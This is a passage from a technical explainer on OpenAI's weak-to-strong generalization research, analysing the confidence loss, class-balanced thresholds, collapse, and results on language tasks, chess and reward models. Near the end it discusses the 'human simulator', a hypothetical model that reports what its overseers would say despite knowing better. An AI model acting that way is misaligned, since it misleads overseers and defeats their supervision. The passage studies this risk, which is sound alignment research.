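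The gradient with respect to the logit is p − T, compared with p − w in naive finetuning. The table shows both gradients for a batch of four questions at α = 0.75, with two predictions above the threshold and two below.

| Student's prediction p | Weak label w | Hardened prediction r | Mixed target T | Push in naive finetuning | Push with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 down | 0.10 down |
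| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.10 up | 0.325 up |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 up | 0.15 down |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | none | 0.075 down |

The student that starts at 0.9 falls only to 0.80, even though its supervisor disagrees. The student that starts at 0.3 moves further from its supervisor, whereas naive finetuning would have moved it closer. The student that starts at 0.1 already agrees exactly with its supervisor, and the loss still makes it more certain than either model was.

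EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a report on experiments with open models, describes the simplest form of the loss, with α = 0.5, as an average of the weak label and the student's hardened prediction. Without hardening, the auxiliary term becomes an entropy penalty, as in soft bootstrapping.

### What the released code does

OpenAI's published code for the experiments builds the mixed target T directly and computes one cross-entropy. Burns and colleagues caution that the code is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings, but say it gives qualitatively similar results when the gap between the models is large and the user averages over several runs. Several of the differences between the code and the paper affect the confidence loss.

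| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of α | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the rest | 0.5 for every student |
| Warm-up | Straight line over the first 20% of training | α creeps up to 0.05 over the first 10%, then jumps to 0.5 |
| Share of "yes" among the hardened predictions | Half of each batch | The average weak label in the batch |
| Starting weights of the final layer | The model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1" | Zero, so every prediction starts at 0.5 |
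| When training stops | Early, according to accuracy on held-out weak labels | After the last step |

The jump in α looks like a mistake. For α to rise smoothly, the code would have to multiply its maximum by the fraction of the warm-up completed. Instead, it multiplies by the fraction of all training completed, which is only 0.1 when the warm-up ends. By default, the student gets up to 10,000 examples, and two passes over them in batches of 32 take 625 steps. For the first 62 steps, α stays below 0.05, so the student trains almost exactly as it would in naive finetuning. At step 63, the student's own answers suddenly make up half the target. Anyone who runs the published code tests this schedule, not the gradual one in the paper.

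The early stopping in the paper works somewhat against the loss, since any check against weak labels favours a student that copies its supervisor.

The code also stops gradients at the hardened prediction by treating r as a constant. As with hard bootstrapping, this does not change the result.

### When a disagreement sustains itself

The auxiliary term helps a student keep its answer, but a confident weak label can still change that answer. Burns and colleagues do not work out how large α must be to prevent this. A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a condition for a single example whose prediction moves freely, with α constant and the threshold fixed at 0.5.

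Suppose the student favours "yes", so that r = 1, and the weak label w is below 0.5. Each training step moves p toward the mixed target T = (1 − α)w + α. If T is above 0.5, p approaches it without ever crossing the threshold. The hardened prediction stays at 1, the target stays where it is, and the disagreement sustains itself. This happens when

(1 − α)w + α > 0.5

Subtracting w from both sides gives α(1 − w) > 0.5 − w, and dividing by 1 − w gives

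α > (0.5 − w) / (1 − w)

When w = 0.2, α must exceed 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. When w = 0, meaning the supervisor is certain of "no", α must exceed 0.5. The same calculation applies when the student favours "no" and the supervisor favours "yes", with 1 − w in place of w.

If α is too small, p falls toward a target below 0.5 and eventually crosses the threshold. The hardened prediction then flips to 0, and the target drops to (1 − α)w, which is below the weak label w. For example, with w = 0.2 and α = 0.3, a student that starts at 0.9 first moves toward 0.44. After it crosses 0.5, the target becomes 0.14, so the student ends up more confident in the supervisor's answer than the supervisor was.

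Because α grows during the warm-up, the student can keep disagreeing with mildly confident labels earlier in training than with very confident ones. The table shows when α reaches the required value under the paper's schedule.

| Weak label w | α must exceed | Reached with a maximum of 0.75 | Reached with a maximum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 4% of training | 7% of training |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 8% | 11% |
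| 0.2 | 0.375 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 12% | 18% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 13% | 20%, but α never exceeds 0.5 |

The two maxima of α therefore have quite different effects when the supervisor is confident. At α = 0.5, a student that disagrees with a weak label of 0.02 has a target of 0.51. It keeps its answer, but so narrowly that a small disturbance could reverse it. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.755, a wide margin. With a weak label of exactly 0, the targets are exactly 0.5 and 0.75.

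With a maximum of 0.75, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, or 27% of the way through the first pass over the data. From then on, in this simplified picture, a weak label can't overturn the student's answer to that question, however certain the supervisor is. The student sees nearly three quarters of its training examples for the first time after that point, so its answers to them come from pretraining and from what it learned on the first quarter of the data.

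Once α is large enough, the student's prediction on any example can settle at one of two values, depending on which side of the threshold it is currently on. With a weak label of w = 0.2 and α = 0.75, a student at 0.55 ends at 0.80 and one at 0.45 ends at 0.05, whatever the correct answer is.

Real training departs from this picture in several ways, most importantly because all examples share the same weights. The student sees each question only twice, so most of the change in its answer comes from steps on other questions. If it wrongly favours "yes" on one question, training on the weak labels for many similar questions can push its answer across the threshold to "no", even though the label on that question alone could not have done so. Shared weights can also move a correct answer across the threshold if the supervisor makes the same kind of mistake on many similar questions, so such systematic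 errors are harder to resist than the formula implies.

The student's predictions also fluctuate from step to step, which matters when the target is close to the threshold. The threshold itself varies with the other questions in the batch. For a threshold t, the condition becomes α > (t − w)/(1 − w). When w = 0.2, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the value α must exceed from 0.375 to 0.5, so an answer that meets the condition in one batch can fail it in another.

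### Penalties on uncertainty

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to improve on naive finetuning, but most did not help. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, made no significant difference, and neither did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also found no improvement from a loss designed for noisy labels, from adding random noise to the weak labels, or from averaging the student's weights during training.

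One of these attempts used the supervisor's confidence instead of the student's, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most certain. The supervisors were usually well calibrated, so this selection should have removed many errors. But it helped only when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped being useful once they reached 70% to 80%.

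The entropy and squared-distance penalties were closer to the final loss. They helped on frozen students but generally did worse than the hardened prediction in full finetuning. They gave negative results when one class heavily outnumbered the other, or when the threshold did not balance the classes.

Burns and colleagues write the entropy term as p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) in the paper, and they kept this form in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The sign is wrong for a loss that training minimizes. The expression equals −0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0 at complete certainty, so minimizing it would make the student as undecided as possible. They said they wanted to push p away from 0.5, which suggests that the formula is misprinted and the experiments used the correct sign.

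These penalties are much weaker at preserving a student's disagreement with the weak label, as the single-example calculation shows. With a weight of 1 − α on the cross-entropy to the weak label, α on the penalty, and w = 0.2 as before, a student that favours "yes" can settle above 0.5 only if the penalty's upward push matches the weak label's downward pull at some prediction above 0.5. This requires α of at least about 0.73 with entropy and about 0.85 with the squared distance, compared with 0.375 for the hardened prediction.

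Even a large enough α does not preserve every student answer. With the entropy penalty and α = 0.75, a student that starts above about 0.67 settles at 0.86, but one that starts between 0.5 and 0.67 falls to the supervisor's answer. With the hardened prediction and the same α, both students move to 0.80. Burns and colleagues do not report the weights they used for the penalties, so this calculation alone is not enough to explain their results.

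### The product loss

Another alternative multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the products so that they sum to one. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8. For "yes" the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and for "no" it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The target is

T = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73

If either model gives a probability of 0.5, the target equals the other model's probability. If both probabilities are on the same side of 0.5, the target is more confident than either. For example, two probabilities of 0.8 give a target of 0.94. In effect, the loss combines the two models' predictions as if they were independent evidence.

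Burns and colleagues treated this target as a constant when they computed gradients. Unlike in the confidence loss, that choice matters a great deal here because T changes smoothly with p. In the example above, the gradient is p − T, or about 0.07, which slightly lowers the student's prediction. If the gradient also included T's dependence on p, it would be about −0.20 and would raise the prediction.

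With the target held constant, the product loss slows imitation but does not stop it. Whenever the weak label is below 0.5, T is lower than p, however confident the student is. If the student in the example reaches 0.73, its new target is 0.64, and the targets after that are 0.54 and 0.44. In the single-example calculation, its prediction keeps falling past the supervisor's 0.4 toward zero. A short finetuning run may end before then, and in the meantime the push is much weaker than the 0.40 of naive finetuning.

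In preliminary experiments, the product loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the confidence loss. A variant that used the geometric mean, taking the square root of each product before rescaling, gave no boost. For a single example, that variant stops moving the student only when p equals w, as does naive finetuning.

The product loss has a practical advantage, though, because each target depends on only one example. The threshold in the confidence loss depends on the rest of the batch. This limits that loss to tasks with few possible answers, because text generation involves many thousands of possible tokens at every step, with no natural balance between them to enforce. Multiplying two sets of token probabilities and rescaling them works for any number of tokens, so Burns and colleagues suggested that the product loss might be adapted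 to text generation, despite its weaker results on yes-or-no questions.

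## Collapse to one class, and the class-balanced threshold that prevents it

A student can achieve a low auxiliary loss without learning anything about the task. If it answers "yes" to every question with near certainty, its predictions have almost zero entropy and, under a fixed threshold of 0.5, almost perfectly match their hardened versions. Yet it would be right only half the time on a balanced test. To guard against this outcome, called collapse, Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch.

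### What happens when confidence is the only goal

The clearest evidence of collapse comes from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps adjusting its parameters after training, using new pictures without labels. A common approach minimizes only the entropy of the predictions. *ZeroSiam* (2025) explains that a model can do this by giving a near-certain answer to every input, regardless of what the picture shows. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) reports that under difficult conditions such models easily end up assigning every picture to a single class. *REALM* (2023) reports the same of two entropy-based methods, Tent and MEMO, when they adapt on one picture at a time. It attributes the collapse mainly to noisy pictures, and mentions high learning rates and mixtures of different changes in the data as other possible causes.

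*CAMA* (2026) proves that entropy minimization amplifies a shared lean. Suppose every example in a batch has the same most likely class. The entropy of one prediction is a weighted average of −log p over the classes, and no term in that average can be smaller than −log of the largest probability. The largest probability is therefore at least exp(−H). Averaging over the batch gives

average probability of the shared class ≥ exp(−average entropy)

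If the average entropy falls to 0.1, the shared class has at least 90% of the probability, and at 0.01 it has at least 99%. A step that lowers the entropy also widens the gap between the top logit and the others, so the same class stays on top and the entropy keeps falling.

A model can favor one class before adaptation starts. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) compared the distribution of classes that image models predicted before adaptation with the true distribution, and found that collapse was more likely the more the two differed. A student language model may well start with such a bias, because its initial probabilities reflect how readily it would continue a text with "1" rather than "0".

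### Why the weak labels may not be enough

The confidence loss keeps the weak label in the target, so it penalizes collapse more than test-time adaptation, which has no labels. Suppose the threshold is fixed at 0.5, α = 0.75, and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. A student that agrees with the supervisor on every question settles at "yes" probabilities of 0.925 and 0.075, with an average loss of 0.27. A student that answers "yes" to every question settles at 0.925 and 0.825, with an average loss of 0.37.

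The collapsed student has a higher loss than one that hasn't collapsed, but small training steps may never get it out of the collapse. On a question with a weak label of 0.3, its loss is 0.46 at a prediction of 0.825 and rises to 0.69 at 0.5, so every small step away from "yes" increases the loss. As in the earlier single-example calculation, a disagreement with a label of 0.3 sustains itself once α exceeds 0.286. Warm-up gives the weak labels some time to separate the questions before α gets that high, and shared weights may separate them further later. But if the supervisor is close to guessing, its labels all lie near 0.5 and barely separate the questions.

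### Half of every batch

OpenAI sets the threshold at the median prediction so that half the batch falls above it. In a batch of eight, any threshold between the fourth and fifth highest predictions splits the batch this way. In the example below, those predictions are 0.65 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.625.

| Student's prediction | Hardened at 0.5 | Hardened at the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
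| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Three predictions above 0.5 receive the label 0 because they fall below the median threshold. The student leans toward "yes" on these questions, but less than on the others in the batch. Labeling them 0 makes sense if the student leans toward "yes" in general but still ranks the questions sensibly.

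If all eight logits shift together, the average auxiliary loss changes at a rate equal to the mean prediction minus the mean hardened prediction. The mean prediction here is about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the mean hardened prediction is 0.875, so the auxiliary term pushes the whole batch further toward "yes". With the median as the threshold, the mean hardened prediction is 0.5, so the term pushes the batch back toward an even split. Collapse also stops being an optimum. If a student gives every question a probability near 0.99, half its predictions are hardened to 0 and each of those has a loss of about 4.6. The average auxiliary loss is then 2.3, compared with 0.01 under the 0.5 threshold.

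However, reversing those three predictions can introduce errors. Suppose the correct answer to the question at 0.6 is "yes" and the supervisor gives it 0.9. Both models are right, but at α = 0.75 the mixed target is 0.225, so the student trains toward "no".

An even split also doesn't guarantee a meaningful one. The classifier in the earlier example, which separated film reviews from restaurant reviews, could split a batch perfectly evenly.

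### When the classes are not balanced

Suppose only two of the eight questions have the answer "yes", and the student's predictions are nearly perfect: 0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The median threshold is 0.125, so four predictions become 1, and at least two of those must be wrong however the student ranks the questions. If the supervisor predicts 0.1 for the question where the student predicts 0.15, the target is 0.775 at α = 0.75 and 0.55 at α = 0.5. Both targets are above one half, although the correct answer is "no".

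The threshold thus assumes a class prior, meaning how common each class is. The assumption held in OpenAI's experiments because Burns and colleagues had balanced the classes beforehand. Where one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples from it at random until the two were equal. A developer with only weak labels could balance the classes only as well as the supervisor can tell them apart.

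The paper reports that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, and improved results significantly in a few settings. This is roughly as expected, since a student that doesn't strongly favor one class has a median prediction near 0.5, so thresholding at the median gives nearly the same labels as thresholding at 0.5. The entropy and squared-distance penalties did badly on heavily imbalanced data, but the paper does not report a separate test of the median threshold on such data.

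For such data it recommends computing the expected share of each class from the supervisor's predictions, as the released code does in every batch. If the weak labels of the eight questions average 0.25, the code hardens two predictions to 1, which is correct. But if the supervisor gives the two positives 0.6 and the six negatives 0.4, the average is 0.45, and the code hardens four predictions to 1 instead of two, even though the supervisor has every answer right.

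Over many questions, a well-calibrated supervisor's average label matches the true share of positives. But a supervisor finetuned on balanced data might not be well calibrated on questions with few positives. If its labels are too positive on average, that bias reaches the student through the threshold as well as the labels.

### Small batches

A random batch is usually unbalanced even when the dataset is balanced, so the median threshold gives some wrong labels even if the student ranks every question perfectly. The table shows the average share of labels that are wrong for this reason when positives and negatives are equally common and sampled at random.

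| Batch size | Chance of an exactly even batch | Unavoidable wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 27% | 14% |
| 32 | 14% | 7% |
| 128 | 7% | 3.5% |

These errors fall on the questions closest to the threshold, where the student is least sure relative to the rest of the batch. They therefore do fairly little harm at a batch size of 32 but are quite damaging at 2, where the student's thresholded predictions are always one "yes" and one "no".

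The method fails with a batch size of one, because a single prediction is its own median. In the released code, comparing the prediction with the threshold then always gives "no". At that code's maximum α of 0.5, the target is half the weak label and can never exceed 0.5, so the loss drives the student toward "no" on everything, which is the kind of collapse the threshold is meant to prevent.

This matters because large models use a lot of memory, so developers often process a batch in pieces. The usual technique, gradient accumulation, computes the loss on each piece separately and adds up the gradients before updating the model. Burns and colleagues avoid the problem in their code by running all the pieces first, collecting the outputs and computing one loss for the full batch. This requires storing the intermediate results for all the questions until the end, or recomputing them.

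EleutherAI processed one question at a time, accumulated gradients over 32 questions, and set the threshold to the median of the 32 most recent predictions. The student's weights change once per 32 questions, so the predictions in this window come from at most two versions of the student. A longer window would make the threshold steadier but would include more outdated predictions. EleutherAI scored its models by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. A bias toward one class that shifts every logit equally doesn't change this score, so the results are weak evidence of whether the running median kept the student's answers balanced.

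A developer can also lower α, which limits the damage from a wrong hardened prediction. If the correct answer is "no", the weak label is 0.1 and the student's hardened label is wrongly 1, the target stays below one half as long as α is under 0.444. But α must exceed 0.444 for a student to keep a correct "yes" when the weak label is 0.1, so lowering α to protect the student from its own errors also makes it follow its supervisor more closely.

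### Balancing without fixed quotas

Clustering algorithms face the same problem in a purer form, since they sort examples into groups without any labels and can always put everything in one group. Information maximization deals with this by rewarding confidence on each example and variety across examples at the same time. For yes-or-no predictions with mean p̄, it maximizes

H(p̄) − average of H(p)

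If every prediction is 0.99, both terms are 0.056 and the result is zero. If every prediction is 0.5, both terms are 0.693 and the result is also zero. If half the predictions are 0.99 and half are 0.01, the result is 0.64. The objective still favours equal classes, but other terms in the loss can outweigh this. A developer who knows that the classes are unequal can replace the first term with a penalty for departing from the known shares.

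Distribution alignment, a technique from semi-supervised learning, adjusts the predictions before they become training targets. It multiplies each class's predicted probability by the class's expected frequency, divides by the model's average prediction for that class, and rescales the results to sum to one. With two classes that should be equally common, this is equivalent to setting the threshold at the mean prediction instead of the median.

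In the first batch of eight, the mean is about 0.65, just under the fourth-highest prediction, so the split is still four and four. In the batch with two positives, the mean is 0.31, and only the predictions of 0.95 and 0.9 count as "yes", both correctly, even though the assumed share was one half. Unlike the median, the mean lets a student that separates the classes clearly predict a share other than the assumed one. Implementations usually average over many recent batches, which makes the method less sensitive to batch size.

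Researchers working on test-time adaptation have also tried discarding the least certain examples. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* describes this as the standard approach but notes evidence that uncertain examples are not always harmful. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* criticizes a batch-based remedy because its assumption is unreasonable when the incoming data are temporarily imbalanced. The same objection applies to the median threshold.

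### Many classes and free text

Balancing is practical only with a small number of classes. With four classes, a batch of 32 could assign eight examples to each. With a thousand classes, or the many thousands of tokens in text generation, most classes would be absent from any batch, so a quota for each would be meaningless.

One way to avoid collapse is to use a loss that does not amplify the student's lean toward one class. The product loss partly does this. When the supervisor is undecided, it leaves the student's prediction unchanged, whereas a hardened prediction would push the student to certainty. But the product loss does amplify a lean that both models share. If both are at 0.6, the product target is 0.69, and it keeps rising as the student follows it. A supervisor that slightly favours "yes" on everything could therefore still lead to collapse over a long run.

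Another way to balance the classes is to turn the task into comparisons. A model that judges written answers can be shown two answers and asked which is better, with the order of the answers chosen so that each position is correct half the time. OpenAI's reward models, which predict which answer people prefer, score each answer separately and pass the difference between the scores through the sigmoid function to get the probability p that the first answer is better. Swapping the answers turns p into 1 − p, so the model cannot favour whichever answer comes first.

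A model that reads both answers together has no such guarantee. One of the methods that the AI agents found in the experiments of Wen and colleagues checks for it directly. It asks about each pair in both orders and gives the student a score

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the probability that the first answer is better and p′ is the probability the model gives to the same position after the swap. A student that always chooses the first position has p = p′ = 1 and scores 0. An undecided student scores 0 as well, because the second factor vanishes. Only a student that is confident and picks the same answer in both orders scores 1.

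The score needs no class prior or batch statistics, because symmetry can be checked within each pair. After ordinary finetuning on weak labels, the method used the score to search for better parameters on unlabelled training examples. It reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat judgments, but it also combined 16 separately trained students and a probe of the strong model's internal representations, so that figure does not measure the effect of the symmetry check alone.

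## What OpenAI's experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles and comparisons between chatbot answers. They report detailed results for the confidence loss only on the language questions, where it brought the largest student, GPT-4, most of the way to its ceiling. The results date from 2023 and cover one family of models. GPT-4 was then among the most capable models in the world, but newer models have since far surpassed it.

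### Models, datasets and tuning

The models had the same architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4 but differed in size. The smallest supervisors were pretrained with about a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the largest with about a tenth. None had been trained further to act as a chatbot. The series did not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so by a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, Burns and colleagues mean one with roughly GPT-2's ability.

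The researchers paired supervisors and students of many sizes on each of the 22 language datasets. Their main plots show the median across datasets. They also plot each dataset separately, with the names replaced by random numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see that the loss failed on some datasets but not which tasks those were.

The first positive results with the loss came from quick experiments that trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. The researchers did not use GPT-4 when tuning the settings for full finetuning, so its results test whether those settings carry over to a larger model. The headline median is a less independent test because it includes the eight datasets used for tuning.

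### Gains on the language datasets

Naive finetuning already worked fairly well on the NLP tasks. Students recovered more than a fifth of the performance gap even when their supervisors were many orders of magnitude smaller. The performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of either model and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

The confidence loss helped most when the size gap between the two models was largest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 90%, the student's score would rise from about 67.5% to nearly 84%.

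Burns and colleagues also give a higher baseline in their summary, where GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the performance gap when trained naively on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. From that baseline, the loss adds about 0.3 to the performance gap recovered (PGR). The larger gain of about 0.55 comes from the most extreme pairing of weak and strong models. They describe the resulting model as close to GPT-3.5 on these tasks in the paper's abstract, but as somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the announcement.

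The loss greatly improved performance on most individual datasets. On many of them, the student recovered nearly all of its ceiling performance, even with the smallest supervisors. But smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive finetuning, probably because their own predictions were less reliable. On some datasets, the loss also helped little or hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in size.

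The confidence loss also had trouble on datasets where larger models do worse even when trained on correct labels (inverse scaling). The loss relies on a large student's own predictions being better than its supervisor's labels, but on these datasets larger students make worse ones. The student's ceiling, its performance when trained on correct labels, also falls closer to the supervisor's performance, which makes the PGR less stable.

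The largest students could also do many of these tasks without finetuning. On seven datasets, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with prompting, which meant giving the model an instruction and perhaps five solved examples. For many tasks, prompting the largest models with correct examples worked about as well as finetuning them on correct labels. When the five examples had weak labels, prompting the largest students matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, but finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better.

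The loss therefore helped most on models whose ability was fairly easy to bring out. This fits its purpose of preserving knowledge the student already has, but it makes the result less informative about abilities that are hard to bring out. Results on open models have been more modest. EleutherAI saw only possible signs of a consistent gain, and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) measured a slight one.

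### Fewer copied mistakes

If the loss works as intended, the student should disagree with its supervisor mainly where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues checked this by comparing the two models' test answers separately on questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. The loss lowered agreement significantly, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. Random disagreement would have lowered agreement on both kinds of question.

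In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, this reveals how many mistakes the student corrected. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, c the share of its right answers that the student keeps, and m the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then

agreement = ca + m(1 − a)

accuracy = ca + (1 − m)(1 − a)

and the difference is

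accuracy − agreement = (1 − 2m)(1 − a)

This is positive only if m is below one half, so in those cases the student corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes. For example, suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, and the student repeats 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 40% of its mistakes. The student then agrees with the supervisor on 73% of questions and is right on 81%.

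Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes even under naive finetuning. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels. They suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble learning another pretrained model's errors from limited data. Earlier research on knowledge distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, had found something similar. Students may therefore resist some bad labels because they can't predict them, and a student that predicted them better would lose that protection.

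There is also evidence that naive finetuning leaves knowledge unused. On a subset of the datasets, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier with correct labels on a frozen model's activations, and it reached 72% accuracy. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they finetuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier with correct ones, the classifier reached 78%. This was noticeably more accurate than the finetuned model's own answers, so the student's activations separated right from wrong answers better than its outputs did. The result supports the reasoning behind the loss, although finding the right direction in the activations took correct labels.

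### Stopping at the best moment

A student that overfits to weak labels gets worse as training continues. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Burns and colleagues tracked each student's accuracy against the correct answers and picked the step where it was highest. They call this cheating because it requires the correct answers, but it shows how much a perfect stopping rule would improve accuracy.

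Across all the language experiments with naive finetuning, the perfect stopping rule raised the PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with the paper's usual rule of stopping according to held-out weak labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the gain over stopping by weak labels was 0.15 for naive finetuning but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. This suggests that students trained with the loss drifted less toward their supervisors' errors. The researchers caution that the best accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

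Less drift late in training probably explains only part of the loss's benefit. If perfect stopping also adds 0.15 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it would lift naive finetuning from about 0.25 to about 0.40, half the level reached with the loss. The rest of the gain would have to come from how the student learned before its performance peaked.

### Random errors and learnable errors

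Two supervisors with the same accuracy can affect a student very differently, because some errors are easier to learn than others. Suppose a supervisor gives hard labels and gets a random 30% of questions wrong. The student cannot predict which labels are wrong, so it minimizes cross-entropy on new questions by predicting 0.7 when the answer is "yes" and 0.3 otherwise. Its average loss is then about 0.61, and rounding its predictions gives the right answer every time.

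If the errors all fall on the longest 30% of questions, the student can bring its loss close to zero by learning to reverse its answers on those questions, and it then repeats every mistake.

Burns and colleagues tested this idea with linear classifiers on one model's representations of science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first n features, with n ranging from 10 to 1,000, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than its supervisor, and its agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels with a random share flipped to match the supervisor's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels.

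OpenAI's researchers also combined random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it filtered out the random errors and learned the systematic ones. This experiment used ordinary logistic regression without the confidence loss, so the result applies only to naive training.

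For full finetuning, they compared naive training with the confidence loss on real weak labels and on artificial labels with the same error rate. To make the artificial ones, they started from correct labels and flipped those on:

- randomly chosen questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was most confident and right

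The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied greatly between equally accurate sets of labels. With real weak labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors, and the confidence loss reduced this overfitting. Students overfit much faster when the errors were on the longest questions, and often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

Burns and colleagues conclude that the loss can help even when errors are easy to imitate. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because their plots for this experiment cover three datasets, two of which were among the eight they had used for tuning. The evidence is stronger that results vary widely between label sets, which means that a PGR measured with one supervisor may be a poor guide to the PGR with another that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes.

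### Weak labels written into the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's yes-or-no answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" A student could match the weak label by repeating that answer. The table shows the average PGR across tasks.

| Method | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
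| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Students trained with naive finetuning performed almost no better than their supervisors. Adding the auxiliary confidence loss improved results on several tasks, but the average gain was smaller than its margin of error, and in most cases these students also generalized poorly.

The warm-up is a likely explanation, although the researchers did not test it. Early in training, the student is trained almost entirely to match the weak labels, and when the label is in the prompt, a capable model can learn to repeat it within a few steps. By the time the auxiliary term has much weight, the student's hardened predictions already match the weak labels, so the term makes the student more confident in the copied answers. Without the label in the prompt, the student takes longer to learn to copy, so it still gives more of its own answers when the auxiliary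 term starts to reinforce them.

The result matters because a future model may be very good at predicting what its human overseers will say, which would put it in much the same position as a student whose prompt contains the overseer's answer. Theoretical work on alignment uses the term "human simulator" for a model that reports what a person would say even when it has better information.

The test is probably harsher than the case of a real model that predicts people well, because reading a label in a sentence is easier than predicting a person's judgement, and a real model would predict some judgements better than others. A PGR near 0.05 is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But the original experiments are probably too favourable, because their students were poor at imitating their supervisors, and the largest students were the poorest. The benefit of the loss for a model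 that predicts people well could lie anywhere between the two results, and the experiments include no intermediate cases to narrow the range.

### Chess puzzles

In the chess experiments, the student was given the moves of a game that led up to a puzzle and had to write the best next move. Supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, and students trained on another 50,000 labeled with the supervisor's moves. The models already had some knowledge of chess because their pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher.

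Naive finetuning on weak labels gave mixed results. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 0.4 when the gap between the models was small. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets but less of it on chess under the same supervisor. Some students with much weaker supervisors even did worse at chess than the same model without finetuning.

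Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size did best on the puzzles. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still. (Reed and colleagues use "bootstrapping" for a different method, in which one network trains partly on its own predictions.) Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Each gap was small enough for naive finetuning to work fairly well. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off under direct supervision, and the largest students gained the most. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on comparisons of chatbot answers.

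OpenAI reports no results for the confidence loss on chess. The loss as defined does not fit the task, because the model writes its move as text and the batch threshold needs a small number of possible answers. The chess results are therefore no evidence for or against the loss, even though it was meant to keep students from losing knowledge to bad labels.

### Comparisons of chatbot answers

The third setting is the closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues trained students as reward models on comparisons from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, with one pass and no early stopping.

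With naive finetuning, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap, and almost never more than a fifth, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Stopping at the actual best point in training would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by only about 0.05.

Generative finetuning, an extra round of training without labels, helped more. The researchers first finetuned the student to predict the text of the conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst, without showing it the rankings. They reasoned that this would make the student represent the differences between good and bad replies more clearly, so that weak labels could bring them out more easily. The extra training also raised the ceiling, so they finetuned the ceiling model the same way before computing the PGR. The PGR still rose by about 0.1 to 0.2, and reached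 0.3 to 0.4 when they added perfect early stopping.

Part of that gain may have come from the replies, since some could have been written by people or by models stronger than the student and may have taught it something the weak labels did not contain. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

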